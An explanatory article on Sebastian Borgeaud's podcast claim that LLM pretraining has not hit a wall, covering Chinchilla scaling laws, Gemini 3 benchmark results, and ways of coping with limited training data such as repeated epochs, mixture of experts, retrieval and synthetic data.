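# Sebastian Borgeaud on whether pretraining has hit a wall

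## Who is Sebastian Borgeaud, and what is the wall he was asked about?

Sebastian Borgeaud is a machine-learning researcher who helped lead pretraining for Gemini 3, the large AI model that Google DeepMind released in November 2025. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, images and other data. In December 2025 he discussed that work on the MAD Podcast, hosted by the investor Matt Turck. Many people in the industry then believed that pretraining had hit a wall, meaning that further effort on it no longer produced worthwhile gains. Borgeaud disagreed, and his opinion is especially interesting because in 2022 he helped work out how large the gains should be.

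Turck (2025), in *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead*, billed the episode as Borgeaud's "first-ever podcast interview", and Borgeaud does not appear to have given another since. The interview marked the launch of Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, then a co-lead of Gemini, had attributed the model's improvement to better pretraining and post-training (the later stages, including reinforcement learning, that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent). Turck began by asking Borgeaud about this "secret recipe". Vinyals has since left Google, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, reported in August 2026 that he was founding a company, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues.

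Borgeaud joined DeepMind after Cambridge and first worked on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He left that field because he wanted to work with real-world data. Three papers on language models followed between December 2021 and March 2022. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Its credits list Borgeaud under the design of the model, the software that spread it over many chips, the dataset and the fine-tuning. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, which draws on passages from a text database as it predicts. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) matters most here. People usually call it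 the Chinchilla paper, after the model it introduced, and Borgeaud shares equal credit for it with three other authors.

Google's first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), names Borgeaud as co-lead for text. By Gemini 3, he was one of the leads of a much larger operation. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3* quotes his estimate from the podcast that 150 to 200 people work on pretraining day to day, across data, model, infrastructure and evaluation.

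### What pretraining tries to lower

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. During pretraining, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

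Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so lower is better. A loss of 1.937 means that the geometric average of those probabilities is about one in seven. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because people's writing is not fully predictable.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls as a power law as models grow, over many orders of magnitude. Researchers now call any fitted formula of this kind a scaling law. It predicts the loss from the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power (or "compute"). These predictions are valuable because a laboratory can afford only one attempt at its biggest model, so it experiments on small ones and extrapolates.

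### The Chinchilla result

Kaplan's group also concluded that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and its dataset only 1.8 times larger. Laboratories largely followed this advice. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked this advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each one. Plotted against model size, the losses for each budget form a valley, with the best size at the bottom. Models on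 one side are too small, and those on the other are so big that the budget runs out before they have been trained on enough data. Third, they fitted a single formula to the final losses from all these runs.

The three methods gave nearly the same answer, that a model twice as large should get twice as many tokens. The team traced part of the disagreement with Kaplan to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to a model shrink during training. Kaplan's group had used one fixed schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

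Chinchilla, the model that tested this, used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which means splitting a fixed compute budget between model size and data to get the lowest loss.

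The formula from the third route is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the floor, the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the price of having a model of limited size, and the third is the price of having trained it on limited data. The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

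Two tenfold increases in compute, starting from Chinchilla, illustrate what this implies for the argument about a wall. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so an even split multiplies both $N$ and $D$ by the square root of ten, about 3.16, at each step.

| Compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss, 2022 fit | Predicted loss, 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
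| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |

In the 2022 fit the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051. Each step gains less than the one before, and neither gains nothing. Measured against the floor, though, there is no slowdown at all: each step removes about 29% of whatever loss remains above 1.69. So a company that spends ten times as much and sees a smaller improvement than last time may be looking at a scaling law in perfect health. (The last row is a long extrapolation. It describes a model more than forty times larger than any that went into the fit.)

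The right-hand column uses corrected coefficients because the published ones were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the Chinchilla paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They had noticed that the published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla itself had used 20, and that the fit's error bars were so narrow that the team would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them. Borgeaud explained on Twitter that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop before it had found the best values. The corrected fit agrees with the other two routes and with the 20-to-1 rule. Its floor is higher, at about 1.82, and its steps are smaller (0.053, then 0.035), but the pattern is the same.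 Besiroglu and colleagues also showed that such forecasts become less precise for larger runs. For the largest runs they considered, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was compatible with the data.

The main finding has held up since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on splitting compute withstands sizeable errors in the inputs. Developers still routinely depart from it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if the aim is the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and a smaller model that trains for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. More accurate formulas have also appeared. In one set of tests in *Skaling* (2026), a new formula's error was about a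 third of Chinchilla's when extrapolating to larger models, although the two were nearly level on the farthest extrapolations, which matter most to the question of a wall.

### The case for a wall

In late 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic anonymously told reporters that their companies' next models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes these reports. OpenAI's model, code-named Orion, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google employees said progress on the next Gemini was slower than they had expected, despite more data and compute. Anthropic's largest model at the time, Claude 3.5 Opus, was late, and employees said it performed worse than it should have for its size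 and cost.

Ilya Sutskever made the idea respectable. He had co-founded OpenAI and had done as much as almost anyone to make scaling the industry's strategy. According to *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an essay from the European think tank CFG, he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and the field was now back in an age of discovery: "Scaling the right thing matters now more than ever." Sutskever ran a company with a stake in the answer, as did two men who saw no plateau, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered "There is no wall." Amodei saw no evidence of levelling off, but added that it could come at any time.

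The belief lasted well into the next year. After Gemini 3 launched, the investor Tunguz wrote in *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage* that the industry had spent 2025 convinced of it. He was arguing that the belief was mistaken, so he had some reason to exaggerate how common it had been.

The 2024 reports are weak evidence. They rest on anonymous impressions, and the digest of them contains no loss figures. The comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is especially hard to interpret because the formula predicts shrinking steps anyway. An outsider could not tell whether the scaling law had broken without knowing how much compute went into Orion and what loss OpenAI had forecast for it. CFG separately argued that even if Sutskever was right, a plateau in pretraining would not mean a plateau in AI, since post-training was still improving quickly and OpenAI's o1 had shown that models do better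 when they use more compute to work through a question before answering.

It does not help that people use the word "wall" for different things.

In the most literal sense, a wall means that the scaling law fails and loss stops falling as predicted. A laboratory can check for this by forecasting the loss of a large run from small ones and comparing the forecast with the result. Outsiders rarely can, because the leading companies seldom publish these numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues did see some bending in their data at high compute. They took it as a sign that the best models might be even smaller than they had estimated, and did not suggest that loss would stop falling. They also acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla.

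Loss can also keep falling while the abilities people want fail to improve. Borgeaud's own early work contains the classic example. When Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with smaller models on a large battery of tasks, scale helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and spotting toxic language, and much less with logic and mathematics. They suggested that next-token prediction might be the cause, since models pick up facts about the world more easily that way than mathematics, but they left open the possibility that reasoning would emerge in larger models. Chinchilla's results were also uneven, though less so. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard text collection, and scored higher on most MMLU subjects, yet it scored 32% to Gopher's 37% in college mathematics and did slightly worse in formal logic. A few points on a single subject may be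 noise, but a lower average loss does not guarantee a better score on any particular test. The complaints about Orion concerned performance, so they fit this kind of wall at least as well as the literal kind. The usual remedy is post-training. As CFG explained, pretraining data contains too few good examples of reasoning and planning, and developers use reinforcement learning to fill the gap.

Scaling could also stop because suitable data or money runs out, even if the law holds and the abilities follow. The Chinchilla paper projected that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and 221 times Gopher's compute, while one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and more than 22,000 times Gopher's compute. In 2024 Amodei put the cost of the latest models at up to $100 million each and thought it could reach $100 billion within a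 few years. Good unused text was also getting harder to find on the web. OpenAI had tried to add to Orion's training data with synthetic data, which a model writes or rewrites, but employees said this had made Orion too much like its predecessors.

The formula doesn't account for such a shortage. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that they were working in the "infinite data regime", where there is more text than a model trains on, so little of it needs repeating. This was nearly true in 2022, though Chinchilla had already trained on its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times. By the time of the podcast, the assumption had weakened enough for Turck to subtitle the episode "What Comes After 'Infinite Data'".

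## What did he say about pretraining gains, and what evidence supports it?

Asked about a "secret recipe", Borgeaud said there isn't one. He said Gemini 3 improved on its predecessor because a large team made many changes and combined them. He added that the team was still finding improvements almost every day. In his view, scale still helps, but it is only one source of gains, alongside better architectures and data.

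As evidence that models really are becoming more capable, he said that they keep improving on benchmarks that keep getting harder, and that Google's own researchers spend more and more time using them. TeamDay quotes him as saying that each generation can clearly "do new things and help us in our research".

Two slogans that people have attached to this argument are not Borgeaud's. "Scaling laws aren't dead (but scale isn't everything)" is Turck's title for a chapter of the episode. "No walls in sight" comes from Vinyals's launch post on X, which Kellogg reproduced in *Evidence that Gemini 3 is very large*. Vinyals wrote that the pretraining team had "delivered a drastic jump" and that the difference between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 was "as big as we've ever seen". He also thought post-training had plenty of room for progress.

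### How small gains compound

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave a similar account in a question-and-answer session at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in late 2025. According to notes published by an attendee, gdymind, Dean said that Gemini 3 came from combining many small ideas, each contributing perhaps 3, 5 or 8 percent. He said the team had tested them in small experiments and in ablations, which change or remove one ingredient to measure its effect.

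Independent gains of this kind multiply. Ten ideas that each add 5% give

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

or an improvement of 63%, where simple addition would give 50%. At 3% each, ten ideas give a factor of 1.34, and at 8% they give 2.16.

gdymind did not record what these were percentages of. They are unlikely to be cuts in loss, because in the 2022 Chinchilla formula, three successive cuts of 5% would take Chinchilla's loss from 1.937 to 1.66, below the formula's floor of 1.69. The most natural reading is that they measure efficiency, meaning a 5% idea gives the result that the old recipe would have needed 5% more compute to reach. Ten such ideas are then worth 1.63 times as much compute, which lowers Chinchilla's loss by only about 0.017. Matching a tenfold increase in compute would take about 47 ideas, which is perhaps not many for 150 to 200 people who find something useful on most days.

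Multiplying the gains is optimistic, though, because ideas overlap. Two filters that remove the same bad web pages help little more than one does. If overlap halved every gain, ten ideas that each gave 5% alone would give a combined factor of 1.28. Some ideas that help a small model may also do nothing for a large one. Every change also makes the training run harder to manage, which may be why Borgeaud talked about having "a certain budget of complexity". TeamDay quotes him as saying that his team often prefers a simpler version of an idea even when it performs slightly worse.

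### What Gemini 3's results show

Google DeepMind published these scores for Gemini 3 Pro and the model it replaced:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Very hard academic questions | 21.6% | 37.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual reasoning puzzles | 4.9% | 31.1% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Factual knowledge stored in the model | 54.5% | 72.1% |
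| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 59.6% | 76.2% |

These are large gains, and outside testing supports them. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that runs its own evaluations, measured Gemini 3 Pro at 37% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than ten points above the previous best model. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked first for accuracy on the firm's own test of factual knowledge.

It is much harder to say how much of this came from pretraining. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, which implies a new pretraining run. The card attributes the improvement partly to changes in the architecture, as Borgeaud did. But Google also trained the model with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and did not disclose the parameter count or training compute. Isolating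 the effect of pretraining would require giving the pretrained versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 identical post-training and comparing the results. Only Google could run this test, and it has not published one.

Some of the scores also depend on how much computation the model uses to answer a question. Gemini 3's optional Deep Think mode uses more. Google's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, gives Deep Think's score on ARC-AGI-2 as 45.1% with code execution. That is 14 points higher than the ordinary mode, with no new pretraining.

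Outsiders' guesses about the model's size vary widely. Kellogg passed on an estimate of 7.5 trillion parameters, then lowered it to about 5 trillion because an assumption about Google's chips had no evidence behind it. Tunguz put the figure at one trillion, the same as for Gemini 2.5. A larger model could account for much of the improvement if Kellogg is right, but if Tunguz is right, better methods or more data must explain it.

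### Separating pretraining from post-training

Researchers can study pretraining and post-training separately in smaller or more open models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 7,000 model checkpoints. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. Base models, which have had no post-training, were already near that score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on competition mathematics and following instructions.

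So post-training seems to add little to what a model knows but to improve its mathematics a lot. If that holds for Gemini, the 17.6-point rise on SimpleQA Verified is the best public evidence that its pretraining improved, and much better evidence than the rise in coding. Rivals' scores in Google's table fit this too. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 both scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, but only 29.3% and 34.9% on SimpleQA Verified. These results don't show whether the pretraining was better or just bigger. Artificial Analysis found that larger open models tend to be more accurate on its factual test, and took Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy as a sign that it is very large.

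Zhang and colleagues also report a result that fits Borgeaud's claim less well. On four of their six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the boundary for a given amount of pretraining compute barely moved between mid-2024 and March 2025. It rose steadily only in mathematics. If pretraining methods were improving quickly, we would expect the same compute to produce higher scores on tests of knowledge too. But this comparison covers open models over less than a year, and Google may have had better methods than the developers of those models.

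Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, controlled both stages themselves. They used chess, because a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games and then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally they applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, where a model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and fitted the score $R$ on held-out puzzles with the formula

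$$R = f(L) + g(N,D)\,\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. $N$ and $D$ are the numbers of parameters and pretraining tokens, as in the Chinchilla formula.

Pretraining affects this formula in two ways. A lower pretraining loss raises $f$, the score that a model reaches with the reference amount of reinforcement learning. Ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost exactly their ranking by final score, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (ignoring the sign). More pretraining data also raises $g$, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning produces a larger gain. The team saw the same pattern in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters, which it tested at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

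Probably no one could divide Gemini 3's gains neatly between pretraining and post-training, because a better pretrained model gets more out of the same reinforcement learning. A gain that first appears in post-training may therefore be partly due to pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning carried reasoning over to a new context reliably only when pretraining had included at least a little material from that context.

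Shen and colleagues also found support for the sceptics. As the total budget grew, the best plan devoted a larger share to reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% to 32%, because further pretraining brought diminishing returns. Nobody knows whether these proportions hold for a model thousands of times larger.

### Objections

Borgeaud has a stake in the answer because he works for Google and was discussing a model he helped build. That is a good reason to discount his general impressions of progress, but it doesn't affect the scores that outsiders measured.

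His evidence from internal use is weaker, because nobody outside Google can check it. Staff may be using Gemini more because the tools around it have improved, or because their managers want them to. They also use the finished product, so greater use doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training improved. Still, he has a reason for wanting evidence besides benchmarks. According to gdymind's notes, Dean said that a public benchmark is useful only for a limited time because models may learn from it.

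The timing of recent progress also raises doubt about how much of it came from pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on it grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Much of the acceleration therefore probably came from post-training.

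Even if Borgeaud is right on every point, continued gains from new methods don't show that scale alone is enough, and some of the people who spoke of a wall were denying only that. Sutskever had said that it mattered to scale the right thing, and Borgeaud said that scale is no longer the only thing that matters. These positions are closer than the headlines suggested. A sceptic who thought that more compute and data *with the same recipe* had stopped producing gains could accept nearly everything in the interview. Gemini 3 is evidence against a wall in abilities, which people confuse with other senses of "wall". It doesn't show whether loss still follows the scaling law, since Google published no loss figures.

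The best reply on Borgeaud's behalf is that companies had released few models that tested scale before late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, similar to GPT-4 from 2023. The first model that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

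*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, offers two explanations for the pause in larger pretraining runs. One is a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations, the next step in OpenAI's old pattern, would have needed at least 200,000 chips for months, when the company had about 500,000 for all its work. The other is that reasoning training offered comparable gains, for a time, at a tiny fraction of the cost. If so, companies paused because they had better uses for their chips, and the pause is weak evidence of what a larger run would have achieved.

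The exceptions complicate this reply. GPT-4.5 did come from a large pretraining run, and many people found it disappointing. You believes that OpenAI thought it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model at the time, according to Transformer, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspected that xAI had relied on brute force and lacked the improvements in method that other companies had made. That would fit Borgeaud's argument quite well, but it would also mean that pure scaling had disappointed, as the sceptics said.

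Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, conceded more than Vinyals did. In an interview on the company's podcast, released two days before Borgeaud's, he said that the company had never really seen a wall, but that there may be diminishing returns. StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025) has a transcript. He complained that people hear "diminishing returns" as "no returns", as if progress had to be either exponential or flat, when "there's a lot of room between those two regimes". He said a new version would no longer double the score on every benchmark, as it might have three or four years earlier, but the improvements were still significant and well worth the investment. He described DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation, and expected to need both.

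This is roughly what the Chinchilla formula predicts. It is also compatible with Vinyals's claim of a record jump, because that jump may have taken a record amount of compute. Hassabis has the same stake in the answer as Borgeaud. His claim about value for money is the hardest to check, because Google has not published what Gemini 3 cost to train.

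## How can pretraining keep improving when data is limited?

Borgeaud told Turck that the field is moving from effectively unlimited data to a data-limited regime, where computing power grows faster than the supply of useful new training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year while the text on the web grows by 3%. Chinchilla's even split between model size and data requires twice as much data whenever compute quadruples, so the need for data grows much faster than the text on the web.

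Text has not run out yet. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough to train on and allows for some repetition. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 270 times the 10²⁶ that Grok-3 passed in early 2025. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that is about four years of scaling. Developers who train small models on more tokens per parameter will use up the stock sooner. At LLaMA-3 8B's ratio, it would be enough for a model of only 160 billion parameters.

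Pretraining can also use data other than text. According to gdymind's notes, when someone asked Dean at NeurIPS whether pretraining data was running out, he wasn't fully convinced, because Gemini had trained on only a portion of the video data. The notes don't include the size of that portion, and it is unclear how much text a given amount of video can replace.

### Chinchilla with no new data

Suppose that Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens were all the data in the world, and that every increase in compute went into a larger model. The Chinchilla formula then predicts these losses:

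| Compute | Data grows with model, 2022 fit | Data fixed, 2022 fit | Data fixed, 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.937 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10× | 1.865 | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| 100× | 1.814 | 1.871 | 1.909 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.853 | 1.892 |

Under the 2022 fit, the first tenfold increase in compute still brings over 60% of the usual gain if data is fixed, but the second brings only about 40%. Without more data, no model size gets the loss below about 1.853. A hundredfold increase in compute, balanced between model size and data, would get it well below that. Under the corrected coefficients, limited data accounts for only 0.075 of Chinchilla's loss, compared with 0.163 under the 2022 fit, and the first tenfold increase gives nearly as low a loss without new data (1.929) as with it (1.921).

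*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that standard scaling laws do not distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones. The formula also has no term for data quality or for how well the training method learns from the data. Hoffmann's team fitted the constants to one dataset and one training method, and improving either would change them. The limit of 1.853 therefore applies to a laboratory that uses each token once and never improves its data or methods.

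### Getting more from the same text

The simplest response is to go through the data again. Each full pass is called an epoch. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much this helps by training models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs. They compared each repeated run with a run that used the same text once, and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same improvement. If $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $D$ the total number including repeats, and $U_{\text{eq}}$ the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss, the value of a repeated token is

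$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

A value of 1 means repeated text is as good as fresh text, and 0 means it is worthless. In the second epoch the value was between 0.87 and 1.02. It then fell. After about $2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$ epochs, where $N$ is the number of parameters, the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one. That is about five and a half epochs at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300.

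In the fixed-data example, five and a half epochs over 1.4 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 4.5 trillion fresh tokens. A 385-billion-parameter model trained this way would have a predicted loss of about 1.854, roughly the limit for an infinitely large model trained with one pass over the text. These estimates are rough because they apply a result from very small models to one a thousand times larger.

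Repeating data also has a limit. Chai and Xiong's fitted curves for 500 million unique tokens reached their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and more compute beyond that point increased the loss. The model had begun to overfit, memorizing its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

But Chai and Xiong kept their training recipe fixed, and Kim and colleagues had already shown that a better recipe moves the limit. Kim's team used only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. With the standard approach of more epochs and bigger models, the models overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team then increased weight decay, which makes memorizing harder by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the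 usual one. With it, loss kept falling as models grew.

They did better still with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters reached a loss that the standard recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much data to match. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised that figure to 5.17. Ensembles need more compute, and the five models together had 700 times as many parameters per training token as Chinchilla. Some of that compute is needed only during training, since a single model with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight such models, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. The largest dataset in these experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/900 as many as Chinchilla's, so the claim that the data savings persist at greater scale is an extrapolation.

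Changing the learning task may also help. Diffusion language models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), they resist overfitting to repeated data much better than next-token models.

Human learning suggests that models could learn far more efficiently. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk, one co-lead estimated that people learn about a thousand times more efficiently than language models. A person may hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on trillions. A colleague objected that evolution has already "pretrained" people, so the true gap may be smaller.

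### Mixture of experts and long context

Borgeaud also expects gains from architecture. In *What's New in Gemini 3.0*, Osmani describes Gemini 3 Pro as a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each layer contains a feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture of experts replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router. For each token, the router gives every expert a score and picks the few with the highest scores. Only those experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores:

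$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}} g_i(h)\,E_i(h)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's internal representation of the token, $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(h)$ is its weight. One model in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 64 experts in each layer and uses four at a time. It has 244 million parameters but uses only 80 million per token, so it needs roughly as much computation as an ordinary ("dense") model with 80 million.

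This reduces the compute needed per parameter, which is valuable when data is plentiful but helps less when data is scarce. In the fixed-data example, even unlimited parameters lower the loss by only about 0.08. Jha and colleagues also found that repeating data harms mixtures of experts more than dense models. They held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were unique. Repetition began to harm the dense models when each token appeared eight times, and the mixtures of experts when it appeared four times. The mixtures still had the lower loss at 16 repeats, but the dense models had the lower loss by 32.

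Total parameters, including those not used for a given token, seemed to determine how badly a model overfitted. The team also found that the assignment of tokens to experts becomes fixed early in training. Each expert therefore trains repeatedly on the same small share of the text, which may be why it memorizes.

Two of the obvious responses to limited data therefore work against each other, but the conflict looks manageable. When the team randomly switched off large parts of the network during training, mixtures of experts beat dense models even at 64 repeats, though they never matched training on all-unique data. Real training runs also repeat only their scarcest sources. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that scarce data tolerates much more repetition when developers mix it with generic text. Jha and colleagues saw this with academic papers mixed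 into web text, but not with code, perhaps because code resembles web text less.

Borgeaud also pointed to long context and attention. A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, which for Gemini 3 Pro is up to a million tokens. Attention lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes each new one. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier token, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the computation. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons each time attention runs, and a large model runs it many times. Forms of attention that need less computation would make long contexts more practical.

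A long context lets a model use a codebase or papers that were not in its training data. This makes up for a shortage of data on a particular task, but it adds no new data for pretraining.

### Retrieval

RETRO, a model that Borgeaud and colleagues introduced in 2021, pursued the same goal differently, by keeping much of its knowledge in a database of 2 trillion tokens instead of in its parameters. The team split the database into chunks of 64 tokens and used BERT, an older language model, to turn each chunk into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. RETRO did the same with each chunk of the text it was working on and retrieved the database chunks with the most similar numbers. Extra attention layers let it use those chunks, and the text that followed them in their original documents, to predict the next chunk.

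With 7.5 billion parameters, RETRO performed about as well on the Pile as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which had about 25 times as many. Some of this advantage came from test passages with near-copies in the database, but the team still found an improvement on passages with little overlap.

RETRO showed that a model can use text without storing it all in its parameters, but someone still has to have written that text. Retrieval and long context may also work best together. According to gdymind's notes, Dean said a hybrid of the two would be great.

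### Synthetic data

Synthetic data comes closest to creating new data. Borgeaud called it interesting but warned that it is easy to misuse. He advised generating the data with a strong model, then checking its effect with small ablations before using it in a large run. He left open whether a model trained on such data can surpass the model that generated it.

The usual objection to training on synthetic data is model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines this as the decline in performance when successive generations of models train on more and more AI-generated data. A model tends to produce common words and ideas too often and rare ones too seldom, so each generation learns from less varied data than the last. The review reports that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, but that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

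Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested mixtures of synthetic and web text. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rewritten in clearer prose or as questions and answers, and the rest was newly written "textbooks". On their own, rewritten text was no better than web text and textbooks were clearly worse. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

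That speed-up probably overstates the benefit of synthetic data, because the web text in the comparison was unfiltered. Part of the benefit of rewriting may come from cleaning up messy pages, which a good filter would also do. Kang and colleagues found that the advantage of adding textbooks seemed to shrink as models grew. Their experiments covered only one generation of training, so they can't rule out a collapse over several.

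Kim and colleagues offer a partial answer to Borgeaud's open question. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, used it to generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the generated text and the original tokens. The new model outperformed both the first model and the best 300-million-parameter model they could train on the real text alone. Its loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the latter. The generated text contained no new facts about the world, so the new model must have learned more from the original data. This doesn't show that a frontier model could write the training data for a more knowledgeable successor.

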